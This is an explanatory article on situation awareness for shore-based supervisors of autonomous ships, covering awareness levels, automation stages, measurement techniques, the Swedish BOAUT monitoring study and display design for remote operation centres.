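# Situation awareness for human supervisors of highly automated systems, and the remote monitoring of autonomous ships

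## What a remote supervisor does, and what situation awareness means

Situation awareness is a person's knowledge of which things around them matter, what those things mean and what will probably happen next. American fighter crews used the phrase for the quality that decided air combat. Mica Endsley, a human-factors engineer, formally defined it in 1988, and researchers have since studied it in air traffic control, nuclear power plants, anaesthesia and ship navigation. It becomes a design problem when a system mostly runs itself, because the person in charge may have nothing to correct for hours and then have to understand a fault within minutes.

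Supervising automation is harder when a ship is monitored from land, because the supervisor is not on board. An autonomous ship can carry out some or all of its functions without human action. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, calls it a maritime autonomous surface ship, or MASS. People monitor such ships, and may control them, from a remote operations centre. The centre is usually on shore, but a definition cited in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) also allows it to be on another ship that has a crew.

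### A watch at a harbour entrance

Neurohr, Saager and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers*, describe an ordinary task for a remote operation centre. A ship under automatic control approaches a harbour whose shape makes berthing difficult. A crew aboard can take over some nautical or technical tasks. A supervisor ashore helps bring the ship in by adjusting what the automation does or by operating some of the ship's functions directly.

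The data link brings the supervisor readings from the ship and the ship's own model of its surroundings, and the control station presents both as images, sounds and sometimes forces felt through the controls. The supervisor also hears from the crew aboard, the harbour office, other ships and the vessel traffic service, which is the public shore service that monitors traffic in the area and informs or advises it. Alarms draw attention to anything unusual. The supervisor can respond by taking some degree of control or by talking to somebody.

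A remote supervisor misses much of what an officer on the bridge picks up without trying, such as a change in the ship's roll, a change in the sound of an engine, or whatever an unplanned look out of the window shows. This information reaches the supervisor only if someone fitted a sensor for it, the link had room to carry it and the display shows it. Every decision in the centre therefore rests on sensor data, as Neurohr and colleagues point out. Their examples of what can go wrong are mostly mundane: dead zones in the signal, jamming, small type, poor contrast, clutter and too much information at once. The worst may be a display that gives no adequate warning that its data are old. A picture that froze 40 seconds ago looks just like a live picture of a quiet sea, but a ship at 10 knots has moved about 200 metres in that time.

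Research on road vehicles raises a similar worry. In *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) argue that awareness in remote driving differs enough from awareness behind the wheel that the standard descriptions of automated driving need rewriting. They want interfaces that strengthen the remote driver's sense of being in the vehicle. Their argument is based on existing literature rather than a trial. A ship's supervisor usually has minutes to respond where a remote driver has seconds, but both lack the same sensory cues.

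### Supervisory control and its modes

Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control. A person sets goals for an automated system, monitors it, and intervenes when needed. Thomas Sheridan of MIT, who did much to establish the field, emphasized that the automated system itself closes the control loop. A ship's autopilot, for example, repeatedly reads the compass, compares the reading with the ordered heading, and moves the rudder without human involvement. The supervisor changes the ordered heading only occasionally but receives information from the system continually.

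This division explains why supervisory control suits long distances. Suppose the link adds a two-second delay. A new heading order takes effect two seconds late, which hardly matters, and the steering stays stable because the fast corrections happen aboard. If the supervisor steers by joystick from the shore, the delay affects every correction. The supervisor sees a swing two seconds after it began and may correct for a movement that has already stopped.

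ISO/TS 23860, the international vocabulary standard for autonomous ships, distinguishes four modes of work in a remote operations centre. The table is based on Neurohr and colleagues' account of the standard.

| Mode | What the supervisor does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic control | Gives instructions to the whole fleet | A fuel-saving policy for certain conditions |
| Tactical control | Influences the decisions of one ship's automation, which keeps hold of the ship | A change of route or speed |
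| Direct control | Overrides the automation and operates the ship's functions | Steering through a lock or up to a berth |
| Monitoring | Observes the ship, its automation and its surroundings, looking for deviations | Watching displays and answering alarms |

A deviation here is any departure from required behaviour, including a failure to act. In the harbour example, one supervisor may use three of these modes within an hour: monitoring during the approach, tactical control to slow the ship for a departing tug, and direct control for the last metres to the quay.

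Tactical control differs greatly from direct control because the remote operator guides or authorises the vehicle's movements without steering it, and road operators have built businesses on this difference. In a Nissan scheme that Mutzenich and colleagues describe, a person in a call centre draws a path around an obstacle and the car then drives it. In Bryan, Texas, the remote operator of a self-driving trolley only authorised it to start again after it had stopped for a pedestrian or an object. This work needs only basic training and leaves less room for human error than remote driving, but the operator must still understand the scene correctly before drawing a path or authorising a restart.

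Monitoring requires the least action of the four, but it has a risk of its own. The supervisor can fall out of the loop, losing track of the automated system and becoming slow to detect or correct its failures.

IMO has a different classification, which readers will meet more often. It drew up four degrees of autonomy for a review of its own treaties, and IMO's *Autonomous shipping* lists them:

- Degree one: the ship has automated processes and decision support, and seafarers aboard operate it. Some operations may at times run unsupervised, with the seafarers ready to take control.
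- Degree two: people control the ship from another location, with seafarers aboard who can take over.
- Degree three: people control the ship from another location, and there are no seafarers aboard.
- Degree four: the ship's operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself.

When IMO first set out the degrees in 2018, it described them as non-hierarchical and noted that a ship could operate at more than one of them during a single voyage. The harbour ship is nearest to degree one while its automation steers and its crew stands by, and nearest to degree two once the supervisor ashore takes the controls. The degrees mix the question of who is aboard with the question of who decides, and they give a designer little help with what the person ashore needs to know. IMO's newer scheme, in the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* adopted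 in May 2026, identifies which functions are autonomous or remotely operated, which person or software supervises each, and from where. Looking at each function separately is better for questions about awareness, since a supervisor may have the engines under control but know very little about the traffic.

### Three levels of awareness

Endsley's definition has three levels. Level 1 is perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, level 2 is understanding what they mean, and level 3 is projecting what will happen next. IMO's definition in the Code has the same three parts and adds the condition of the ship's own systems to what a person must perceive.

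While the ship from the harbour example is still in open water, it is heading north at 10 knots. A ferry 3 nautical miles east and 3 nautical miles north of it is heading west at the same speed.

At level 1, the supervisor notices a contact on the starboard bow, a little over 4 miles away, and reads its course and speed. The supervisor also notices that the automation, not the crew, is steering.

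Level 2 is understanding what these readings mean. The distance to the ferry is shrinking while its bearing stays the same, so the two ships are on course to collide. Under the COLREGs, the international rules for preventing collisions at sea, when two power-driven vessels cross, the one that has the other on its starboard side must keep out of the way. The autonomous ship therefore has to give way to the ferry.

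Level 3 is projection, or predicting how the scene will develop. Each ship is 3 miles from the point where their tracks cross and is travelling at 10 knots. If both hold course and speed, they will reach that point together in 18 minutes, so their closest point of approach, meaning the smallest distance between them, will be zero. The supervisor also has to predict whether and when the automation will turn to starboard, and whether there will still be room for the turn so close to the harbour.

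The levels are useful when something goes wrong, because different failures need different remedies. A supervisor who never saw the ferry among forty other symbols needs a less cluttered display. One who saw it but wrongly thought it had to give way needs help interpreting the encounter, perhaps a mark on the chart showing which ship must give way. A third may understand the encounter but assume that the automation is about to turn when it has no turn planned, and a bigger, sharper radar picture would not correct that mistake.

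In Endsley's model, people do not go through the levels in strict order, because their goals and expectations direct their attention from the start. A supervisor who knows the ferry timetable, for example, looks for the ferry before it appears. With experience, people also build mental models, which are organised knowledge of how such situations usually develop. An expert can therefore avoid much of the piecing together that overloads a novice's memory. Both too much work and too little reduce awareness, and a supervisor watching a ship that is running well more often has too little.

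### Four stages of automation

Endsley's levels describe what a person knows. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed a matching description of what a machine does, in four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. In the Code, IMO defines a "control action" using nearly the same four stages.

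For the ferry, acquiring information means detecting it with radar and cameras and tracking it with software. Analysis means calculating the closest point of approach and warning that it is too small. The decision might be to turn 30 degrees to starboard. Acting means sending the order to the rudder.

Two highly automated ships can give their supervisors quite different work. On the first, the machine acquires and analyses information, but a person chooses the manoeuvre. That person has to think about the ferry, because the ship won't manoeuvre until they choose. The second ship automates all four stages and turns unless the supervisor objects, so most of the time the supervisor contributes nothing.

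The supervisor also still needs to understand any stage that is handed to a machine. Suppose the tracking software confuses the ferry with a nearby navigation buoy. The next calculation will be arithmetically correct but will treat the ferry as stationary, and the display will show the reassuring result just as it shows correct ones. To catch the error, the supervisor needs some view of the water that doesn't depend on the tracking software. Designers of remote centres disagree about how extensive that view should be and how often the supervisor should check it.

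### How researchers measure awareness

Critics have called the concept of situation awareness circular, because an officer's mistake is taken as evidence that he had lost situation awareness, and that loss is then used to explain the mistake. Measuring what the person knew separately from the outcome avoids this problem, and three methods are mainly used to do so.

Endsley's own technique for measuring situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter stops a simulation at a moment the participant cannot predict, blanks the screens, and asks questions such as where the ferry is, which ship must give way, and how many minutes remain. The answers are checked against the simulator's record, so the scores are objective, and they can be separated by level of situation awareness. But the method tests memory, so a supervisor who did not memorise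 the ferry's speed gets no credit for knowing exactly which panel shows it. The technique is also limited to simulators, because a real ship cannot be paused.

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which Francis Durso and colleagues developed with air traffic controllers, leaves the displays running during questioning. The participant first signals that they are ready for a question, and the delay before that signal is used to measure workload. The time they then take to answer is used to measure awareness, since somebody who knows the answer, or knows where to look, replies quickly. SPAM therefore gives credit for knowing which panel to check, which SAGAT does not. Its weakness is that a question can give the participant a hint. For example, asking a drowsy supervisor about the ferry's course draws their attention to the ferry, which spoils an experiment on whether they would have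 noticed it unprompted.

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique, SART, simply asks people to rate themselves, usually after the task. The ratings fall under three headings: the demand that the situation made on attention (D), the attention the person had available to supply (S), and their understanding (U). The score is

SA = U − (D − S).

Self-rating is cheap, interrupts nothing and works aboard a real ship, but people can't report what they failed to notice. In an invented example using a seven-point scale, a supervisor who never saw the ferry remembers an easy watch and rates understanding 6, demand 2 and supply 5, for a score of 9 (6 − 2 + 5). A colleague who saw the ferry and worked hard to deal with it gives ratings of 5, 6 and 6, and gets a lower score of 5 (5 − 6 + 6) despite having noticed more.

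The link between situation awareness scores and performance is uncertain. One meta-analysis found that the two were closely related, but it included only statistically significant positive correlations, which nearly guaranteed that result. Studies of remote supervision are more trustworthy when they also report whether people caught the fault and how long they took. Self-ratings alone are best treated as evidence of how confident people felt.

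### How far remote operation has come

There were still few crewless or remotely operated ships in May 2026, though trials were increasing, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026). MarineLink's *Autonomy Offshore* reports that the present market is mostly small uncrewed craft that survey seabeds and inspect pipelines and cables, usually in national waters under national rules. It describes large crewless cargo ships as a longer-term challenge.

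Norway has examples of both. In *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*, Krogness describes Reach Remote 1, a 24-metre vessel that maps and inspects the seabed with nobody aboard, and Marit, an electric cargo vessel built to cross the Oslofjord without a crew. Marit still carries two people, who can take control while the ship awaits final approval. Engine-room supervision has already moved ashore, where one chief engineer in a remote operations centre oversees three ships that sail without one. The partners want approval to move the navigator next and the captain last. Much of this account comes from SINTEF and Kongsberg Maritime, the research institute and the manufacturer behind the work, so its optimism about the next steps warrants some caution, especially while Marit still has people aboard.

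Elsewhere, survey companies have gone furthest with remote operation. Ocean Infinity says in MarineLink's *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn’t Mean Operating Without People* that one centre on shore can run several of its vessels at once on coastal surveillance in the Middle East. In August 2026 the company agreed with Singapore's port authority to hold trials in the port's waters (CNA, *MPA, Ocean Infinity to trial autonomous and remote marine operations in Singapore*). A busy port is a much harder test for a remote supervisor than an empty survey ground. OMS Group opened a centre in Singapore in September 2026 and has put certified master mariners at its controls, according to MarineLink's *OMS Group Opens Remote Operations Centre in Singapore* (2026).

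The equipment is more developed than the thinking about the people who use it. In *MASS Momentum*, Kei (2026) complains of "insufficient focus on how people will supervise, interact and intervene in autonomous systems". Kei is a vice president of ABS, a classification society that sets technical standards for ships.

### Four approaches to design

Designers have approached that question in four ways. One is to give the supervisor a continuous picture of the ship and its surroundings, as close as possible to standing on the bridge. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes a prototype centre of this kind, built around camera views. Another is transparency, which means displaying what the automation perceives, how it reasons and what it plans to do. A third approach assumes that nobody can watch a ship all day when it is running normally, so it alerts the supervisor only when needed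 and concentrates on restoring awareness quickly. The fourth designs for the whole team, so that the people ashore, any crew aboard and the vessel traffic service together have the knowledge that none of them has alone. A centre can combine these approaches, for instance by keeping its screens sparse until an alert and then showing the camera view beside the automation's plan. Designers disagree about which approach to rely on first.

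## Local and global awareness: which hazards and deviations each side can see

Which of these approaches a centre should rely on first depends on what its supervisor is there to catch. A Swedish project, Boundaries of Autonomy (BOAUT), studied that question in 2020 and 2021 and published its final report in 2022. KTH's *BOAUT* lists four partners of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm: Carmenta, RISE, Vindö marin and Undheim systems. The Assuring Autonomy International Programme, a partnership between the University of York and Lloyd's Register Foundation, funded the project.

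The University of York's *Boundaries Of AUTonomy (BOAUT)* explains that the project aimed to learn whether a monitoring centre on shore could help make autonomous ships as safe as crewed ones. *Engineer-Centred Design Factors and Methodological Approach for Maritime Autonomy Emergency Response Systems* (Asplund and Ulfvengren, 2022), published in the journal *Safety*, describes the project's trials in detail. Asplund led the project.

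### Two pictures of the same water

Local awareness is the picture a ship builds of its surroundings from its own sensors. Global awareness is the picture a supervisor builds from many sources besides that ship. These include charts, weather warnings, telephone calls, the vessel traffic service and the Automatic Identification System (AIS), through which ships broadcast their identity, position and course.

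The ship's picture and the shore's picture each contain information that the other lacks. A kayak carries no AIS transmitter, so it may appear on the ship's camera but not ashore. The shore picture includes the position of a diving team that has telephoned the traffic service, which the ship's picture does not show. Suppliers already use this difference to sell equipment. Kongsberg's *The shore side of transitioning to autonomous shipping* describes a system that gave a remote operations centre at Wintam a broader view than any ship-based system could. The company expects that view to matter more once a single centre operates ships for several owners.

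A scene is the state of the water, weather, traffic and ship at one moment. A scenario is a sequence of scenes, together with the actions and events that lead from one to the next. A situation is the part of a scene that bears on a decision somebody has to make now, so the ship's software and its supervisor can face different situations in the same scene. For example, the software may treat a fishing boat ahead as an object to pass at a safe distance, while a supervisor who has just heard on the radio that the boat is towing nets knows that the safe distance is different.

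Mission limits are the planned route and the safety limits, such as those on clearance or speed. Within these limits, the owner expects the ship to handle every identified hazard by itself.

The York programme's general guidance, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Body of Knowledge*, has a branch on identifying and mitigating deviations from required behaviour, including faulty sensing. A ship can deviate in this sense while staying on its planned route, for example by holding its course towards a ferry when the required behaviour is to leave the route and turn aside. The supervisor can see the route on the chart, but has to work out for himself whether the ship is behaving as it should.

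### What is left for a person to do

BOAUT assumes that an owner deploys an autonomous ship only when confident that it will handle every identified hazard within its mission limits. If so, the supervisor has nothing to add on those hazards, because the ship will either deal with them or bring itself to a safe state. That leaves hazards the ship does not recognise, either because nobody identified them or because the engineers who did misjudged what they could lead to.

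Asplund and Ulfvengren argue that designers normally build a workstation around the tasks its user will perform, but cannot define tasks, design a display or write a procedure for a hazard that nobody foresaw. They call this an unknown unsafe scenario, a term from ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles.

A person ashore could then make the ship safer in three ways:

- by catching a silent deviation, where the ship does something wrong and reports nothing;
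- by judging a signalled deviation, where the ship reports a fault or an unplanned change and somebody has to decide whether its response is sound;
- by spotting an omitted deviation, where the ship keeps to its route although information available ashore shows that it should leave it.

A ship can leave the conditions its engineers designed it for without detecting it, and then it raises no alarm. Asplund and Ulfvengren excluded these silent deviations from their study and regard them as a matter for automated monitoring, through data analytics and diagnostics. This division of labour makes sense because software, unlike a person, can compare readings every second of a voyage.

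The ship does not report an omitted deviation either, but the deviation stays within the project's scope because something else alerts the supervisor. In the BOAUT prototype, software ashore compared each ship's route with restricted areas and AIS traffic, and notified the supervisor of any conflict. The supervisor still had to work out which picture was wrong.

### Who has which information

The project sorted its scenarios by where the first sign of trouble comes from.

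| Scenario type | What the ship reports | What other sources show | What the supervisor has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal fault | A fault in one of its systems, sometimes with a new route | Charts and traffic along the route | Whether the ship can still do what it plans to do |
| Unexpected local awareness | An object or area ahead, usually with a new route | Nothing at that position | Whether the hazard is real and the response adequate |
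| Global awareness that contradicts the ship | A route with no hazard on it | A hazard on that route | Whether the outside information is right, and how to get the ship clear |

Asplund and Ulfvengren describe ten scripted scenarios. Three begin with a fault aboard the ship, and two begin with something that only the ship's sensors have detected. In the other five, information ashore differs from the ship's own.

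One of the fault scenarios shows why a supervisor needs to consider fault messages together. The engine malfunctions, and the ship recalculates its route. Then its AIS equipment fails, which prompts no change of route. Then the radar fails, and the ship recalculates again because its speed has become a risk. Each message makes sense alone, but the supervisor has to combine them to see that the ship has an unreliable engine and far fewer means of detecting other vessels.

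### A detour around something the shore cannot see

In one of the scenarios that begin with the ship's sensors, the ship avoids an area that appears on no display ashore.

1. The ship sends its planned route to the centre and then reports its position continuously.
2. A notification arrives. The ship has changed its route because of a restricted area ahead.
3. The supervisor looks at that position on the centre's chart and finds no restricted area.
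4. The supervisor opens the ship's own data to find out where the area came from.

The script allowed for two causes. Fog may have closed in locally, and the ship's sensors detected it before any shore source reported it. In that case the ship's reading is correct, the camera image should confirm it, and the supervisor only needs to check that the new route is safe.

Alternatively, the ship may be using an old chart that marks a restriction no longer in force, in which case the camera shows clear water. The detour may do no harm, but the chart could also lack newer restrictions, so the supervisor has reason to doubt the rest of the route.

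The two causes produce the same notification, and the message that distinguishes them may be hours old. In the script, the ship has probably already sent a health message about its outdated chart, when it did not yet matter. A supervisor will miss that message if they look only at current alarms, or if their display drops minor messages once somebody has acknowledged them.

### Divers known ashore but not aboard

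In the opposite case, the ship reports nothing unusual as it follows its route, and its sensors show open water. An outside system then alerts the centre to a temporary restricted area on the route, where divers are working. The supervisor checks the ship's data and finds no sign of the area, so the ship will carry on through it.

The order of the supervisor's actions matters. Suppose the ship is 2 nautical miles from the divers and travelling at 10 knots, so that it will reach them in 12 minutes. If the supervisor spends five minutes on the telephone confirming the report, seven minutes remain. If the supervisor first slows the ship to 5 knots and then makes the same call, about 19 minutes remain when the call ends, ignoring the time the ship takes to lose speed. If the report proves false, slowing down will have delayed the ship by only a few minutes.

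When asked when the ship's failure to react would become worrying, one operator in the trials said it already was. The operator would slow the ship, if the job allowed it, and contact whoever had the right to decide. The operator also thought a traffic operator should be able to drop the anchor when there was no time to call anyone. Swedish traffic services can only advise, so the person who first hears about the divers may be unable to stop the ship.

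The case also depends on someone having recorded the dive, because people ashore can correct the ship only with information they have collected. One participant pointed out that a traffic service monitors only its own area, while a dive can begin anywhere along a ship's route, including places that no authority monitors.

### Eight practitioners and a scripted prototype

The eight participants came from the Swedish Maritime Administration, which provides pilotage and vessel traffic services, and the Swedish Transport Administration, which operates road ferries and has procured some that should eventually run autonomously. Two participants shared a session and the others had one each. Sessions lasted up to three hours, and each participant worked through three to five of the ten scenarios.

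The prototype used Carmenta's traffic-monitoring software. It showed the AIS positions of real ships on a sea chart, and the researchers added simulated autonomous ships. Selecting a simulated ship opened panels showing its route, its camera and radar images, and a colour-coded diagram of its systems' health.

The researchers deliberately left other information out. When participants wanted to know more or call someone, they told an interviewer, who supplied the answer. They also talked through their reasoning as they worked, a method called think-aloud interviewing. This way, the researchers could learn what information people would look for as well as how they used what was on the screen. The scripts fixed the hazard in advance, but the interviewers did not tell participants what it was.

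The most troubling finding is that experience led people to seek mundane explanations. Several participants said that ships meet all the time and that an autonomous ship must handle meetings by itself. In several instances, participants then did not examine a clear warning about such a meeting. One missed changes in the sensor data during a conversation and reacted only after seeing the camera image of a boat without AIS. This participant was satisfied because the ship had already corrected its course. The habit is hard to unlearn because that judgment would be right on most days.

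Participants could also miss a fault inside the ship. One cleared a warning without noticing that several components had failed. The participant checked the new route, found it safe, and noticed that it no longer ended at the original destination, but reasoned that the ship could add the missing part later. In the script, the failed components meant that the ship would have trouble getting through a narrow strait. The prototype as well as experience may have contributed to the lapse, since the participants were new to the prototype and had to open a panel to see the health diagram.

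One participant called remote monitoring a computer game that an interested fifteen-year-old could manage, provided the teenager called in experts when something looked wrong. Asplund and Ulfvengren observed that the participants' own reasoning about hazards was far more complex than such remarks suggested. They concluded that a centre should be designed for an expert in maritime hazards, who need not be an expert navigator because someone else could supply navigation skills from a distance.

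Such experts may also notice risks that the ship's designers overlooked. One participant at first dismissed a warning about a group of kayaks, which radar and cameras ought to detect easily, but then realised while thinking aloud that a worried kayaker might turn back, and the ship's course change would no longer be enough. Taking control of the ship for such a small risk would be excessive, so the paper suggests letting the supervisor give the ship a cue, such as "one kayak is turning back", and leaving the manoeuvre to the ship's software.

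The sessions also addressed how much a supervisor should see. When a collision is imminent, Asplund and Ulfvengren would show only the two vessels and any other hazards relevant to their paths. When there is more time, the display could add past movements, predicted tracks and the signals the ships have exchanged. A participant with piloting experience warned that people strip down their displays to suit themselves, and that a colleague who takes over in unfamiliar waters may suddenly need the water depths that someone else has hidden.

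Local knowledge also helped. One participant's service tries to prevent ships from meeting at a particular point, especially in fog, and most captains and pilots who know the area already avoid meeting there. A supervisor who follows ships along a whole coast may not know about this point. The paper therefore recommends that charts mark such critical areas and their hazards. It also found that people managing traffic were as likely as people managing a fleet to have to act first, so both groups need a usable explanation of what the ship is doing.

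Engineers will probably limit a ship's software to a few predefined information sources, because each extra source gives attackers another way in. A person ashore can still use unverified information, such as a call from a passing yacht. The display then has to show both the report and how certain it is, or an unconfirmed call will look the same as a radar contact.

The University of York singles out three of these problems for more work: how to use reports from the public reliably, how to add human insight to the ship's reasoning without a full takeover, and how to avoid blaming operators for failures they could not meaningfully influence.

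### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. York describes BOAUT's result as a safety concept for the ship and the centre together. Written out as an argument, it makes four claims:

1. Within its mission limits, the ship handles every hazard that its owner has identified.
2. When the ship reports a fault or an unplanned change, the supervisor can diagnose it in time to act.
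3. When outside information contradicts the ship's route, the supervisor can find out which is right and get the ship clear in time.
4. Automated monitoring catches the deviations that the ship does not report.

The owner must supply evidence for the claim about identified hazards, and whoever builds the monitoring must supply evidence for the claim about silent deviations. BOAUT's trials are relevant only to the two claims about the supervisor.

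Giving the centre its own claims is useful. Neurohr and colleagues explain that existing methods treat remote control as another function of the ship and assess the centre within the ship's hazard analysis. They propose a database of safety material for a generic centre, so that assessors do not have to start again for each ship. BOAUT's argument points to issues that such a database would have to cover and that a ship-centred analysis can easily miss, such as whether anybody records dives outside the traffic service's area.

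What the supervisor needs to do also depends on how much of the ship still works. If most of the automation is sound, the ship can keep making the decisions while the supervisor supplies cues and checks doubtful information. If large parts have failed, the supervisor has to operate what is left, and the remaining automation must not issue commands that contradict the supervisor's.

Asplund and Ulfvengren see a dilemma for the firms that build these systems. A supervisor depends most on the engineers' information when most of the engineers' technology has broken down, which is also when the firm is most exposed to blame. A cautious firm might therefore switch off its information services in an emergency and leave the operator with rudimentary controls. Asplund and Ulfvengren would rather have firms keep learning after delivery by collecting reports of odd behaviour and near accidents from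 everyone who encounters the ships. They also want firms to support employees who informally bring in outside knowledge and share it between departments, since formal procedures are unlikely to anticipate every useful source. They acknowledge that they inferred these recommendations from talking to operators, and their study did not examine any engineering firm.

### How far the argument holds

Real deployments fit the assumption about owners only loosely. New Atlas reported that when the ferry MF Estelle made a crossing in central Stockholm under supervision from Norway, 600 kilometres away, operators also stood by in the cabin to intervene. The Norwegian cargo vessel Marit still sails with two people who can take control. These arrangements cover foreseen failures as well as surprises. A supervisor in that role needs practised procedures for particular failures, but BOAUT's reasoning gives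 no grounds for writing them.

Confidence is also hard to justify for a new kind of ship. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* notes that risk models for autonomous ships lack historical data. Analysts partly make up for this by studying how control can become unsafe or by linking estimated probabilities in a network, but the results still need checking against experience. *At least as safe as manned shipping* adds that risk assessment covers only the "known unknowns". That limit is compatible with BOAUT, which includes a supervisor only to handle hazards beyond it. The greater difficulty is that an owner with little evidence can also be confident but wrong about identified hazards, and the supervisor would then face failures that BOAUT assigns to the ship.

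The scenarios do not fit the assumption well. Any mariner would list fog, kayaks, divers, an outdated chart and a broken radar as hazards, and every participant called the scenarios highly relevant. The trials therefore show how people reason when a ship mishandles a familiar hazard. The researchers could hardly have scripted a hazard that nobody had foreseen, but they kept the failures hidden from the participants, which is probably as close as a simulation can come to an unforeseen hazard.

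The evidence from the trials is also weaker than York describes. York says the project demonstrated and validated how operators can detect and diagnose hazardous deviations in time to mitigate them. But Asplund and Ulfvengren were studying how people reasoned, so they did not treat success or failure in a scenario as a result, and they report no detection rates or response times.

With only eight people, such figures would have been imprecise anyway. Even if all eight had caught the same fault, the true miss rate could still have been as high as 31% at the usual 95% confidence level. The sessions were also unhurried, as the paper acknowledges, and asking people when they would start to worry hints that there is something to worry about. Supervisors working alone and under time pressure might do worse. The trials are good evidence that experienced people can explain away a real warning, but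 they don't show how often this happens.

The study was also entirely Swedish. It predicts that the country would mainly affect who becomes involved first, since elsewhere that might be a private fleet centre rather than a public traffic service. But the country may matter more than that, because a supervisor with the power to stop a ship may look for different information from one who can only offer advice.

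The framework seems to have been little used since. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) reviewed 22 projects from the York programme, including BOAUT, and found that only one, on artificial intelligence in the Welsh ambulance service, had applied a method for understanding the wider system of work around the technology. By that standard BOAUT is incomplete, because its participants talked about divers, pilots and traffic services but the project did not systematically map how these people pass information to one another.

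Silent deviations are the largest gap. Suppose again that a ship's tracking software mistakes a moving ferry for a navigation buoy. The ship reports no fault or change of route, and its health diagram shows nothing wrong. If the ferry broadcasts on AIS, global awareness allows the supervisor to investigate, because software ashore can compare the ferry's track with the ship's route and issue a warning. The software cannot make this comparison for a kayak or a yacht without AIS.

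The safety case relies on automated monitoring to cover what is left, but BOAUT did not build any. ALADDIN, a sister project in the York programme, developed software to detect anomalies and diagnose faults in marine autonomous systems. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Maritime* page lists related research from 2021 on underwater gliders, small uncrewed craft that collect ocean data. Such software learns what normal readings look like and flags unusual ones, so it is suited to detecting a failing component that makes a vehicle behave oddly. It is less likely to catch the ferry error, because a ship that tracks a supposed buoy and holds its course produces normal readings. A monitor that takes its data from the same tracking software would repeat the mistake.

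People may therefore have to catch some silent deviations, despite good reasons to doubt that they can do so reliably. The UK government's *RO Competency Tables* already require a remote operator to recognise correctly when an automated or autonomous system needs intervention, and the wording does not limit this to cases the ship has reported. To meet that requirement, an operator needs some view of the ship and the surrounding water that does not depend on the ship's own alarms.

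## First approach: give the supervisor a continuous picture of the ship and its surroundings

Advocates of a continuous picture of the ship and its surroundings argue that a supervisor who has followed the whole voyage needs no catching up when something fails. The supervisor already knows about a nearby ferry, a fog bank or an engine that has been running hot since noon. An officer on the bridge stays informed in much the same way, so advocates treat the move ashore as a loss of information and try to design displays that restore it.

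The European Union's MUNIN project (2012–2015) planned a centre of this kind. *Situation awareness in remote control centres for unmanned ships* (2014) explains that the project's ships would carry a crew into and out of port and cross the ocean without one, while people ashore monitored them continuously. Ole Andreas Alsos, who heads the Shore Control Lab at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), describes the aim as creating "presence". In Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Situation awareness by design*, he argues that designers have to start from situation awareness and cannot add it at the end.

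Advocates of this approach want the supervisor to follow the automation even while it works well. Ottesen, in *Situation Awareness in Remote Operation of Autonomous Ships*, accepts that capable automation can usually act unobserved without harm. But each unobserved action leaves the operator's mental picture a little more out of date, so the operator may be out of the loop when the automation fails.

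### Ship sense

Researchers use the term "ship sense" for the feel for a vessel that people develop aboard it. According to *From desk to field* (Man, Lundh and colleagues, 2015), it comes from watching the waves and the available water, reading the instruments, feeling the hull roll, pitch and slam, and knowing from experience how slowly the particular ship responds. Good handling means keeping the ship's movement in balance with wind, water and traffic, which earlier research calls "harmony".

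Going ashore removes many of these cues and replaces the single scene outside the window with several screens, so much of the work becomes scanning the screens and matching one to another. Man and colleagues also doubt that an experienced navigator can simply apply old habits to this work. *Foundation models on the bridge* adds that losing cues at level 1 of awareness can then impair levels 2 and 3.

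Some lost cues matter more than others. *Advancing maritime technology* (2024) cites a study which found that mariners get most of their perceptual information by sight, followed by balance, temperature, sound and smell. That ranking supports the use of cameras, but a sensor reading is a poor substitute for some of the other cues. MUNIN proposed a round dial, borrowed from aviation, to show pitch and roll. Ottesen points out that the dial works only while somebody concentrates on it, whereas a person aboard notices a heavy roll while doing something else. Moving the operator's chair or the picture might restore the sensation, but it could also cause motion sickness.

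### Deriving a display from the supervisor's goals

In *ROC architecture framework*, Gernez, Mallam and colleagues write that the maritime industry lacks dedicated design guidelines for remote operation centres. Designers can start with goal-directed task analysis, which is used to identify what the supervisor is trying to achieve.

An analyst interviews experienced people and breaks their main goal into smaller ones. The analyst then lists the decisions each smaller goal involves, and what the person would ideally perceive, understand and project to make each decision. The analyst ignores how people get the information today, because the aim is to establish what they need before anyone chooses a screen.

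In *Situation awareness information requirements for maritime navigation*, Sharma used the method to sort the information navigators use during pilotage into the three levels. Haffaci (2021) applied it to docking, where a pilot must plan well ahead because a ship can take up to 30 minutes to stop.

For the autonomous ship approaching the harbour, one goal is to keep a safe distance from traffic. An illustrative analysis of the meeting with the ferry might look like this:

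| Decision | Level 1: perceive | Level 2: understand | Level 3: project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the ferry a danger? | Position, course and speed of both ships, and the age of the data | Closest point of approach compared with the required clearance | Positions of both ships over the next 18 minutes |
| Which ship must give way? | The ferry's bearing, type and signals | The ships are crossing, and the autonomous ship must give way | Whether the ferry will hold its course |
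| Does the supervisor need to act? | Who or what is steering, the ordered heading and the planned route | Whether the plan includes a turn and there is room for it | Clearance after the turn, and the latest moment at which turning still works |

Radar equipment already calculates the closest point of approach, but the latest moment for a turn takes more work. If the autonomous ship turns to starboard by an angle θ when the two ships, travelling at the same speed, are each still d nautical miles from the point where their tracks cross, the clearance will be

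c = d(1 + sin θ − cos θ) / √(2 + 2 sin θ).

For a turn of 30 degrees, this gives about 0.37d. If the mission limits require half a mile of clearance, the ship must start turning at least 1.37 miles before the crossing point, so just under 10 of the 18 minutes remain before it has to turn. A 60-degree turn gives 0.71d and leaves almost 14 minutes. Both figures ignore the time the ship takes to swing. A supervisor could hardly calculate this while watching the ferry, but software can show the minutes remaining beside the ferry's symbol.

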